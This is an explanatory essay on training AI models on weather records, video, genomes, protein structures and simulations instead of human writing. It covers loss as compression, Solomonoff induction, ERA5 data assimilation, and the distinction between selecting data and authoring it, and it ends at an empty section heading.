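# Training AI on Sensor, Video and Scientific Measurement Data Instead of Human Writing

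## Prediction, compression and what a model inherits from its data

Most large AI models in public use, especially chatbots, began by learning to predict text that people had written. Their knowledge, habits and blind spots come largely from the people who wrote the books, web pages, code and forum posts they learned from. Some researchers instead train models on recordings of the physical and living world. Polymathic AI, a research initiative supported by the Simons Foundation, grew out of this contrast. In Tompa's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*, Polymathic AI's leader, Shirley Ho, objects that models built from text and web media are "not grounded in physical reality". In 2025 the initiative released Walrus, which predicts how fluids and fluidlike systems move, from merging stars to bacterial colonies, and AION-1, which learned from telescope images and the spectra of stars.

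Four kinds of model carry most of the evidence on what such data does.

- Weather models take the state of the atmosphere at one moment, as a grid of temperatures, winds and pressures, and output the state some hours later, which then serves as the next input. Most of them learn from decades of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that fits a physics-based model to observations.
- Video models learn to predict missing or upcoming frames, or a compact summary of them, from the frames nearby. Developers use them to generate clips and to let robots test an action in prediction before carrying it out.
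- Genome models treat DNA as a long string over four letters and learn to fill in the next letter or a hidden one. Biologists use the resulting probabilities to judge which mutations are likely to do harm.
- Protein-structure models, of which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best known, take the sequence of amino acids in a protein and output the positions of its atoms in space. They learn from structures that laboratories have measured, together with the sequences of related proteins.

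### Learning by prediction

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict or reconstruct a large body of data. For a language model the task is next-step prediction. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did follow gets a higher probability next time. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the step-by-step probabilities:

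$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) focuses on the difference between contexts that have one sensible continuation and contexts that have many. "The capital of France is" nearly determines the next word, whereas many words could follow "She opened the".

This set-up doesn't require words. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write weather forecasting in the same form, as the probability of the next atmospheric state given the present and past ones, usually in steps of 6 to 12 hours. In the other common task, reconstruction, the developer hides part of a record or adds noise to it, and the model learns to restore the original. In both cases the right answers are already in the data, so nobody has to label them, which is why pretraining can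 use so much data.

### Loss as code length

Training needs a score for each prediction, usually the logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that an outcome of probability $p$ takes roughly $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode, so likelier outcomes get shorter codes. Cross-entropy loss is the average of this score over the data.

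Take a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and three models that differ only in the probability they give to heads.

| Model's probability of heads | Cost of a head (bits) | Cost of a tail (bits) | Average per toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 3.322 | 0.469 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 0.677 |

Encoding 1,000 tosses takes 1,000 bits with the first model and about 469 with the one that has the right bias. Compared with the latter, the overconfident model uses slightly fewer bits for each head but far more for each tail. No model can average below 0.469 bits per toss, because the tosses are inherently unpredictable. This minimum is called the irreducible loss. The rest of the loss, 0.531 bits for the first model and 0.208 for the overconfident one, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

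A procedure called arithmetic coding produces a file whose size is close to the total of these bit counts. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities, keeps the piece that matches the symbol that occurred, and repeats. Under the 0.9 model, the sequence head, head, tail leaves an interval of width 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Specifying a number in that interval takes about $\log_2(1/0.081)$, or 3.6 bits, which is the sum of the three bit counts in the table. Someone with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the tosses exactly. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that standard language-model training already optimizes for maximum compression. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) uses the same equivalence to calculate how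 much a model compresses sound recordings directly from its loss.

Because of this identity, compression also measures how well a model trained on one kind of data predicts another. Delétang and colleagues trained a small model, with 3.2 million parameters, on Wikipedia text alone. It compressed Wikipedia text to 17% of its raw size but expanded photographs to 216% and random bytes to 224%, so it did hardly better on photographs than on noise. Chinchilla, a far larger model from 2022 trained mostly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% and speech to 16.4%, better than PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%), which were designed for images and audio. Chinchilla's figures leave out the size of the model, which would far exceed the savings on a one-gigabyte file, but they do show that a large text model can pick up patterns in unfamiliar data from the input it is processing. In *Compression via Pre-Trained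 Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues found that small models can do well on several kinds of data at once if they are trained on them, but generally transfer poorly to other kinds.

### The shortest program and the ideal predictor

The cost in bits of a record depends on the model that does the coding. In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a measure that belongs to the record alone. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer $U$, meaning a computer that can run any program:

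$$K_U(x)=\min\{\text{length}(p): U(p)=x\}$$

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of one thousand 9s in a row, which have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A random thousand-digit number has high complexity because the shortest program that prints it has to contain the number. The complexity of a typical record of 1,000 tosses of the biased coin is close to its coded length, which is about 469 bits plus a short decoding program. Coded length can also be much greater than complexity. A coder that treats the digits of π as random uses 3.3 bits for every digit, although a short program can print them all.

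The choice of computer matters, but only up to a point. Any universal computer can run programs meant for another once it has an interpreter, that is, a program that translates between them. The interpreter has a fixed length, so for two universal computers $U$ and $V$

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c_{UV}$$

where the constant $c_{UV}$ depends on the two machines and not on $x$. For natural machines the constant is modest, as *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* argues, and for a very long record it hardly counts. For a short record it can decide everything: *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that for any string, however complex, someone could build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. There is a practical obstacle as well. No procedure can work out $K$ for every string, since some candidate programs run for ever and no general test picks them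 out. Any compressor gives an upper bound on the true value and nothing more.

Ray Solomonoff, who reached these ideas slightly earlier, wanted them for prediction. Solomonoff induction weighs every program whose output begins with the data so far and gives short programs more weight:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Here $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, the same as the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Suppose the first houses on a street are numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number could be 4 or, under some odder rule, 5. Solomonoff induction gives both rules some weight but makes 4 more probable, because counting takes a shorter program than the odder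 rule does.

If a program, deterministic or probabilistic, generates the data, this predictor's total squared error over an endless sequence stays below a limit proportional to the program's complexity. This limit also depends on the machine $U$, and a sufficiently poor choice of $U$ makes it arbitrarily large, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Even the ideal predictor therefore has an initial bias, set by whoever chooses $U$.

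*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that language models approximate this ideal. The mathematics in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) suggests a more guarded conclusion. A flexible enough model that minimises its loss over a pool of sources ends up averaging the predictions of all of them, weighting each source by its share of the pool and by how well it has fitted the sequence so far. If the shares followed $2^{-\text{length}}$, the result would be Solomonoff induction. In a collection of human text, however, the shares reflect how often people write in different ways, and there is no reason for those frequencies to track program length.

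A model whose loss is even slightly above the minimum can do very well on typical data and still fail on sources that are rare in its training data. For a source with share $w$, and a model whose loss exceeds the minimum by $\eta$ bits, Li and Teng show that the total error can grow in proportion to $\log_2(1/w)+\eta/w$. If the share is one in a million, the first term is about 20, and an excess loss of a thousandth of a bit makes the second term 1,000. The same excess is barely noticeable when averaged over the whole pool.

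### What a text model takes from its authors

The human-data prior is the set of expectations that a model learns from human-made training data and falls back on when its input does little to determine the answer. In statistics, a "prior" is the set of probabilities one starts with before looking at the case at hand.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured one simple thing a language model inherits from human writers, which is how often they use each word. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a series of prompts that ended in "we can find the ..." and varied only the opening. "In the Louvre" narrows the answer to a few things. "In this world" barely narrows it, and there the model's prediction leaned much further toward the words that are most frequent in written text, which are the ones a typical writer is most likely to use next whatever the subject. The lean depended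 on the information in the prompt, not its length. When Liu and colleagues spliced two encyclopedia articles together, the lean jumped at the join and then faded as the new topic became clear. When they shuffled the words of an article, it never faded. Word frequency is only a small part of what writers leave in their text, and their topics, opinions and styles of reasoning are much harder to isolate as a single number.

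The prior can also override an input that does determine the answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, was asked to decode messages in a simple cipher. Its accuracy was 51% when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule is equally definite in both cases. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date, but the test still illustrates how a model that decodes unreliably falls back on what people usually write.

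Some habits that models seem to inherit from human text come from a later stage of training. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, chat models mostly answer 7, which is also the most common choice among people asked to name a digit. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. All 15 spread their choices less evenly after tuning. Gemma 3 4B went from a fairly even spread over the numbers 1 to 30 to putting practically all its probability on 17. Before tuning, the models already mildly avoided the two ends of the range, as people do. Odd behaviour in a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence about its pretraining data.

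### Average weather, and preferences that no data supplied

Many weather models are trained on squared error, and when uncertain they drift toward average weather, much as an uncertain text model drifts toward the typical writer. Squared error is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome at each point of the map, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible futures. If a storm is equally likely to reach either of two cities, the best forecast by this score puts half a storm over each, which will not happen. Beucler and colleagues explain that a sharp storm forecast in the wrong place would count as two mistakes, one where the storm is missing and one where it is falsely present. The starting state matters less as the forecast reaches further ahead, and *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*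 (2026) proves that training on squared error then pushes predictions toward the long-run average.

Models can avoid this blur if they train on a score for the whole range of outcomes, which lets them output many separate, sharp forecasts. A single forecast from *FourCastNet 3* (2025) shows no visible blurring even 60 days ahead, when the details of the starting weather are mostly useless for prediction. At that range, such a model produces plausible weather like that in its training record rather than an average of the whole record.

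A blurred forecast drifts toward an average that comes from the data, but the blurring comes from the score, which a designer picked. Researchers use the term inductive bias for preferences that a model has regardless of its training data. In weather models, these include the length of the time step, which hides fast changes, and filters that discard fine spatial detail. The preference for frequent words comes from the data, since Liu and colleagues found no trace of it in untrained models, and it appeared within the first few thousand steps of training. Training on air pressure or DNA instead of text replaces what a model learned from human writing but leaves the designer's choices unchanged.

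Three questions determine whether replacing human writing with sensor, video and scientific data achieves what its advocates hope for. First, does such data free a model from the human-data prior, given that people decide what to measure and process nearly every record before a model receives it? Second, does it raise the limit on what a model can do, or only set a new limit where the physical record runs out? Third, does it make the model's behaviour easier or harder to predict, given that most people have a fair idea of how a typical writer would finish a sentence but almost none of how a genome sequence would continue?

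## What counts as data from a physical process

Air pressure readings and DNA sequences are physical-process data, meaning recordings whose values come mainly from a natural process and not from an author's choice of words. The word "mainly" covers a lot of human work. Somebody decided where to put the barometer, threw out readings that looked wrong, converted a voltage into a pressure and chose what the model should forecast. Four checks find most of the places where people enter a dataset:

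- What did people choose to measure, and with which instruments?
- Which of the resulting records did they keep?
- How did they turn the raw signal into the numbers that the model receives?
- What do they ask the model to predict?

Human choices shape even data that looks like plain sensor output. In *A Phenomenological AI Foundation Model for Physical Signals*, Lien, Galindez Olascoaga and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 0.59 billion sensor readings, from electrical current to fluid flow, and describe it as free of built-in physical knowledge and inductive bias. But they rescaled every signal to run from 0 to 1, so the model can't tell whether a temperature changed by one degree or a hundred. They also cut the signals into segments with a fixed number of readings, regardless of sampling rate, so a segment could cover a second of one record and a day of another. They note that every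 sensor adds its own noise and distortion, and that models of this type are very sensitive to changes in sensors and processing.

### How ERA5 combines measurements with a physics model

ERA5, the reanalysis that most AI weather models learn from, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives the state of the atmosphere from 1940 onwards, on a grid with a spacing of 31 km and 137 vertical levels, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). No instrument measured most of those values. Weather balloons rise from a limited number of sites, usually twice a day, and satellites record radiation, not temperature or wind. ECMWF fills the gaps through data assimilation, which works in a cycle:

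1. A physics-based forecast model starts from the previous estimate of the atmosphere and runs forward a few hours. Meteorologists call the result the background. It has a value everywhere, including places where nobody measured anything.
2. Software gathers the observations from a 12-hour window and rejects suspect ones, partly by checking how far they lie from the background.
3. For each remaining observation, a formula called an observation operator works out what the instrument would have recorded if the model's atmosphere were the real one. For a satellite, this means calculating radiation from temperature and humidity.
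4. An optimisation procedure adjusts the state at the start of the window until the forecast from it agrees as well as possible with both the background and the observations.
5. The model runs forward from the adjusted state. That run supplies the values that go into ERA5 and the background for the next window.

This method is four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var, which ECMWF also uses for its daily forecasts, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. In simplified form, step 4 looks for the starting state $x$ that minimises

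$$J(x)=(x-x_b)^{T}B^{-1}(x-x_b)+\sum_i \big(y_i-H_i(M_i(x))\big)^{T}R_i^{-1}\big(y_i-H_i(M_i(x))\big)$$

Here $x_b$ is the background, $y_i$ is an observation, and $H_i$ is the observation operator. The forecast model $M_i$ carries the state forward to the time of $y_i$. Specialists have to estimate $B$ and $R_i$, which describe the expected errors of the background and the observations.

Suppose the background puts the temperature at 10°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12°C. If the thermometer's typical error is also 1 degree, the result is 11°C. If its typical error is 2 degrees, the thermometer gets a quarter of the background's weight and the result is 10.4°C. With no useful observation nearby, the result is 10°C, which comes entirely from the model.

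The forecast model supplies part of nearly every value in ERA5 and almost all of some. It is a 2016 version of ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Some of its code solves the equations of motion for air. Other parts approximate processes too small for a 31 km grid, such as individual clouds and gusts, using simplified formulas whose constants people have tuned. ERA5's rainfall values come from the model's short forecasts. ERA5 also assimilates less than 5% of the available observations, according to *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026). ECMWF is now producing a successor, ERA6, with newer code and a 14 km grid, and plans to publish the first part towards the end of 2027. ERA6 will give many different values for the same past weather.

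An AI model that learns from ERA5 therefore learns partly from the IFS. *Enhanced land surface data exploitation using machine learning in weather prediction systems* (De Rosnay, 2026) reports that AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecasting model, picked up the effect of ERA5's snow assimilation just by training on the finished product. Its snow cover matched satellite data better than that of the IFS, so a model can inherit a human-written procedure and still outperform the system it came from. A model can also inherit faults. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko et al., 2026) names rainfall and surface temperature as variables with known biases in data like ERA5. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) reports that two AI models had a weaker form of the physics model's day-night error pattern and suggests that they may have inherited it from their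 training data. That is less certain, since calm nights may be hard for any system to forecast.

The dependence usually continues after training. Every six hours, ECMWF combines a short forecast with about 60 million quality-controlled observations, and AIFS starts its forecasts from the result.

### Forecasting directly from observations

Several groups are trying to remove the physics model altogether. Some of their systems forecast from observations alone but learned from reanalysis, while others learned from observations as well.

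Aardvark Weather turns raw observations into a forecast, and *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* presents it as a single model that can replace the entire conventional pipeline. But its developers trained it to reproduce ERA5, so it belongs with the systems that learned from reanalysis. *Huracan* (2025), which describes a system that makes many alternative forecasts at once, notes that a system trained towards ERA5 will learn some of its biases, even if it no longer needs a physics model after training. Aardvark's accuracy is also modest. According to *HealDA* (2026), it equals or beats ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast only at the longest ranges, where its maps are visibly smoothed. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce Aardvark's published scores at weather stations from the one fully tuned version that was released.

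ECMWF's *GraphDOP* (2024) dropped reanalysis from training too. The model compresses 12 hours of readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations into an internal description of the atmosphere. It then moves that description forward in time to predict what the same kinds of instrument will record over the next 12 hours. Burrows (2025) stresses that the training used no model fields, observation operators or equations of motion. In mid-2025 the forecasts still had many deficiencies compared with the IFS. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues later reported much better scores for June 2022 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. GraphDOP's error for temperature near the ground began at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the IFS at the same resolution, and stayed lower until day 4. Its surface wind forecasts were better out to day 10. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were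 about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS was more accurate. Errors were larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow.

A newer ECMWF model, AIFS-DOP, learned from about 40 years of observations. Rivera (2026), a former forecaster at Spain's weather agency, describes it in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* as competitive with the IFS on several measures several days ahead, especially in the tropics. Rivera notes that the comparison covers a single year, 2021 to 2022, and uses the IFS version from that period. ECMWF now runs two prototype versions daily, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km. De Rosnay reports that the approach can also produce a 40-year global reanalysis in less than a day, which might eventually give AI developers a training set produced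 without the IFS.

For short forecasts over a limited area, observations are already enough to beat established physics models. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a system that uses no physics-model output at any stage. Over the United States, it generally beat the main operational models near the surface for up to 18 hours, though after about 14 hours its temperature forecasts at weather stations were slightly less accurate than those of the best American model. It was weakest along the Canadian border because it had too little information about weather arriving from outside its area.

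People still influence these systems through the other checks. ECMWF's prototype uses only some of the available instruments. One of its inputs is wind estimated from cloud movement in satellite images, and the software that calculates the clouds' height commonly relies on temperatures from a physics-based forecast. Raw readings can also be wrong. Rivera recounts how a few buoys reported impossibly low pressures, which led the model to produce small storms that did not exist. ECMWF responded by comparing incoming readings with the model's previous forecast and rejecting those that differed too much, as in step 2 above but with a learned model in place of the IFS. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that a service relying only on observations would be more vulnerable to interruptions and recalibrated instruments.

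### Video

Web video reflects more human choices than any weather record. People point a camera at what interests them, start recording when they expect something to happen and cut the dull parts. Each cut changes the scene in a way no physical process would. Actors follow scripts, and explosions may be computer graphics. Much of the footage shows people, often talking, so a model that also trains on the soundtrack still learns from human language.

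Human vision also subtly influences what image and video files contain. Cameras record three colours because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, and compression software discards detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. A file may therefore lack a faint flicker or a slight difference in shade that is physically important.

No one frames or edits each shot from a fixed camera above a road or a bird's nest, but someone chose where to put the camera and may keep only the clips in which a motion detector went off. Robots also record joint angles, motor currents and contact forces, which let a model connect an action with its effect. In many robot datasets, however, a person steers the arm, so the way it reaches for a cup reflects that person's habits, even though the way the cup slides still depends on friction.

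### Protein structures and genomes

The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold, has more than 200,000 entries. Most come from X-ray crystallography, which requires a protein to form an orderly crystal, and many proteins do not. Proteins embedded in cell membranes and those with long flexible stretches are underrepresented compared with their numbers in living cells. Cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules and needs no crystal, has filled part of this gap, but it works best on large, stable molecules. Scientific interest also skews the archive, because laboratories have solved the structures of some enzymes and drug targets hundreds of times but have never solved those of most proteins in nature.

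The protein coordinates used to train AlphaFold are partly inferred. A detector records a pattern of X-ray spots, from which a crystallographer calculates a map of where the electrons are and fits a chain of atoms into it. The fitting software pulls the lengths and angles of chemical bonds towards standard values, which matter more when the map is blurrier. The ERA5 weather dataset mixes measurement and expectation in a similar way, although the bond standards come from very precise measurements of small molecules and leave little room for judgement. Floppy regions produce no clear map, so crystallographers usually leave them out. AlphaFold still has to output one set of positions, even for a protein that constantly changes shape.

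Evolution produced nearly all of the DNA and RNA sequences found in genomes, but people choose which genomes to sequence. They have concentrated on humans, disease-causing microbes, crops and laboratory species such as mice and fruit flies. Databases hold more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19 but none for most microbial species, partly because few of those species grow in a laboratory.

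A sequencing machine records flashes of light or changes in electric current, which software converts into letters and joins into longer sequences. This process failed on repetitive DNA for years, and about 8% of the human genome was missing from the standard reference until 2022. Roughly 70% of that older reference came from a single donor. Developers of genome models filter the data further. For example, the Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for its Evo 2 model as a safety measure. People have shaped the letters themselves only in cases like bred crops and engineered laboratory strains.

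### Simulated physics

Polymathic AI's model AION-1 was trained on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five telescope surveys. Its model Walrus was trained on simulations from the Well, a collection of about 15 terabytes that covers 19 scenarios. The values in the Well come from programs that solve equations, because no instrument can record the density and velocity of the matter throughout two merging neutron stars. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* nonetheless describes both models as learning from "real scientific datasets".

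The human choices are easy to see in an earlier project by some of the same researchers. In *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models*, McCabe, Regaldo and colleagues used two-dimensional simulations of four kinds of system, including a dam break and a compressible fluid. For each, people had chosen the equations, the range of starting states and a rule for what happens at the edges. In the compressible fluid, whatever leaves on one side comes back in on the other, which doesn't happen in a real container. Yet when the model had to learn an unfamiliar fluid, pretraining on these simulations helped much more than pretraining on a larger amount of ordinary real-world video.

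| Data | What people measure | Which records they keep | How they process the signal | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | Weather at stations, balloon sites, aircraft and satellites | Under 5% of available observations | Blend them with a physics-based forecast | The next state of a complete grid |
| Direct observations | The same, plus instruments that ERA5 does not use | Readings that pass quality control | Calibrate them, and convert some into winds | Future instrument readings |
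| Web video | Whatever someone chose to film | Clips that people thought worth posting | Edit and compress for human viewers | Missing or future frames |
| Fixed cameras and robots | Chosen places and tasks | Often only periods with activity | Compress images and align sensors | Future frames or readings, sometimes after an action |
| Protein Data Bank | Proteins that someone wanted to study | Those that crystallised or imaged well | Fit atoms to a map, with standard bond lengths | One structure for each sequence |
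| Genomes | Mostly humans, pathogens, crops and laboratory species | Readable samples that pass developers' filters | Convert signals to letters and join fragments | The next or a hidden letter |
| Simulated physics | Nothing directly | Runs over a chosen range of settings | Solve chosen equations on a grid | The next state of the simulation |

### Selecting data and authoring it

People selected the data in every row of the table, but they or code they wrote created the values in only some rows.

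A little notation shows why the difference matters. Let $c$ be a situation, $y$ what happens next, and $p(y\mid c)$ how often nature produces that outcome. If people keep such a record with probability $s(c,y)$, the archive contains outcomes in the proportions

$$q(y\mid c)=\frac{s(c,y)\,p(y\mid c)}{\sum_{y'}s(c,y')\,p(y'\mid c)}$$

When the decision depends only on the situation, $s$ cancels and $q$ equals $p$. For example, having many weather stations at airports doesn't change how the temperature there drops after a cold front passes. A model trained on plenty of airport data learns the right pattern for airports but learns less about mountains.

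When the decision to share a recording depends on the outcome, the archive misrepresents how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a glass near the edge of a table falls one time in a hundred, and people post half of the falls but only one in a thousand of the times it doesn't fall. The glass then falls in about 83% of the posted videos. A model trained on these videos would learn to predict a fall, even though every fall in them obeyed the law of gravity. Protein structures have a milder version of this problem, since a protein that switches between a rigid and a floppy shape is more likely to enter the archive in the rigid one.

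An author's choices replace $p$ itself. An animator can make the glass float, and only the writer determines the next word in a novel.

Selection can in principle amount to authorship, but only if there is an enormous amount of it. Someone who searched through random strings of letters until a sonnet turned up would have chosen every word of it. Keeping a fraction $f$ of nature's records shifts their distribution by at most $\log_2(1/f)$ bits per record, measured as the extra code length needed to encode the kept records with a code built for nature's own frequencies. Keeping one in a thousand gives about 10 bits, while picking out one particular sonnet of 600 characters, from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, takes about 2,850. Ordinary selection therefore can't have determined the thousands of coordinates in a protein structure. It can still bias the data if it acts on the quantity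 of interest, as when about five bits were enough to turn the falling glass from a rare event into the normal one.

The phrase "human-data prior" has to refer to human authorship. If human selection were enough, even a file of random noise would qualify once somebody saved it, and the phrase would no longer distinguish anything. The features of text models that gave rise to the term, such as their tendency to use common words, come from what people wrote and not just from which pages a developer collected. Selection is better described as sampling bias, which new measurements in neglected places can reduce. More data of the same kind does not remove the effect of authorship, since another decade of ERA5 would be produced with the same IFS code.

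By this standard, models trained on genomes or direct observations are largely free of the human-data prior, while models trained on web video inherit much of it. A model trained on ERA5 inherits it partly, most strongly where observations are sparse and the data relies on how ECMWF's programmers represented the atmosphere. Simulated data comes entirely from code that people wrote, but that code expresses regularities physicists found in nature, so a model trained on it inherits their approximations rather than a typical writer's opinions or phrasing.

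Developers sometimes have to rely more on model-generated values to compensate for gaps in measurement coverage. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues trained part of their model on surface observations, including those from about 5,000 airport stations and some 15,000 others, mainly in Europe and North America. Its predictions were strongly biased in the Andes, the Himalayas and parts of the high-latitude oceans, where there were few or no measurements. They therefore added 2,000 artificial stations at random locations for every hour of data and assigned them values from ERA5 or ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. This greatly reduced the biases without reducing accuracy at real stations held out from training.

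## Is a physical process simpler to describe than a human author?

Avoiding human authorship is one reason to train on physical-process data, and simplicity might be another. The argument from simplicity has four steps:

1. The laws of physics have a short description.
2. The shorter the description of a data source, the lower the limit on an ideal predictor's total error.
3. Physical records come from the laws of physics, whereas text comes from human authors, who are far more complicated.
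4. Physical records should therefore be easier to learn than text.

The limit on total error is a theorem, and the laws of physics may well have a short description. The case that physical records are simpler to describe than human authors is much weaker, because the laws alone don't generate any record, and authors are also physical systems that obey those laws.

### How short the laws are

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) applies the theory of ideal prediction to physics and roughly estimates the length of a program that simulates the universe. The standard model of particle physics and the theory of gravity fit on about one page, including some 20 measured constants such as particle masses. Defining the symbols and the underlying mathematics takes two more pages. Hutter guessed that a program based on these equations would fill ten pages, or 20,000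 bytes, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long.

The guess could be very wrong, because physicists have no agreed theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and Hutter concedes that the axioms on those pages probably contradict each other. But even a 200,000-byte description would be smaller than a single photograph from most phones.

### The limit on total error

For a record made of 0s and 1s, the exact limit on the total squared error of Solomonoff induction is

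$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the source, meaning the true probabilities behind the data, and $x_{<t}$ is all the bits before position $t$. The true probability that the next bit is 1 is $\mu(1\mid x_{<t})$, and Solomonoff's predictor estimates it as $M(1\mid x_{<t})$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the records the source could produce. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities, and $\frac{\ln 2}{2}$ is about 0.35.

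The proof starts from the predictor's weighting of programs by $2^{-\text{length}}$, which gives every record at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that the source gives it. Encoding a record with $M$ therefore takes at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than encoding it with the true probabilities, however long the record is. A prediction that is off by $d$ adds at least $2d^2/\ln 2$ bits on average. Summing these extra bits over all steps gives the inequality.

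Solomonoff published the result in 1978, and it holds for any source whose probabilities a program can compute. For a source with no randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a related limit. The probability that the predictor does not assign to the correct bit, summed over the whole sequence, is at most $K\ln 2$.

With Hutter's figure of 20,000 bytes, $K(\mu)$ is 160,000 bits and the limit on total squared error is about 55,000. A predictor that gives a probability of one half to a bit that is certain has a squared error of 0.25, so the limit equals the total error from about 220,000 such predictions over an endless record.

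The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to. It compares predictions with the true probabilities, not with actual outcomes, so it leaves out the irreducible loss. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses on a sequence that a program can compute exactly. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the number of wrong guesses is roughly the complexity of the sequence. On a random source, even someone who knows the true probabilities keeps making mistakes. Solomonoff's predictor makes more, but the excess grows only with the square root of that person's total.

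The theorem also gives only an upper limit on errors, so when the description is long, the errors can be large but need not be. For example, if a coin's probability of heads is a number with a million random decimals, describing it takes over three million bits, yet a predictor that knows only the first three decimals does almost as well as one that knows them all. Similarly, a human author's next word is not necessarily hard to predict, even if describing the author would take an enormous number of bits.

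### A starting state and a pointer

Laws of physics relate one moment to the next. Newton's laws give the future positions of the planets only once someone supplies their present positions and speeds. To produce a particular record, a program also needs to know where in the universe to look:

$$K(\text{record})\le K(\text{laws})+K(\text{initial state})+K(\text{pointer})+c$$

The pointer specifies one instrument and one time interval, and it includes instructions for reading the values. The constant $c$ accounts for the code that connects the parts.

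Hutter's main point is that a theory of everything has to include a pointer to what the observer sees, because otherwise a worthless theory would rank best. A very short program can print the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string. Every finite string appears somewhere in it, including a complete description of the universe. But specifying where to find that description takes about as many bits as the description itself. Hutter therefore proposes judging theories by the length of the theory plus the length of the program that extracts what an observer sees.

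Hutter's estimate of the pointer is tiny for an observer in a universe like ours. If we list every star that has ever existed in order of formation, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out Earth from the eight planets takes 3 more bits, one person from 7 billion takes 33, and one second of an 80-year life takes about 32.

The same reasoning applies to a text, because its author is part of the simulated universe:

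$$K(\text{text})\le K(\text{laws})+K(\text{initial state})+K(\text{pointer to the author})+c$$

A novel can be described using the same physical laws and initial state as a barometer's record, and specifying the writer's location takes about as many bits as specifying the instrument's. Code that turns finger movements into letters is longer than code that reads a dial, but probably by thousands of bits, not billions. If the initial state is simple and nothing happens at random, a novel has a description of roughly 20 kilobytes, which is shorter than the best compressed file of most novels. Short physical laws are therefore no reason to think that a barometer's record is simpler than a novel.

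Nobody could use this description to predict text, because nobody knows the initial state, and finding the right pointer would mean searching the simulated universe for an author whose words match the text so far. The program would also have to simulate about 14 billion years before it reached the first word, whereas a language model has to produce a token in a fraction of a second. If quantum events are truly random, the pointer also has to record every outcome that affected the text, from the clumping of matter in the early universe to the mutations behind the author's genes, and it would soon be longer than the text itself.

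### Tegmark's simple universe

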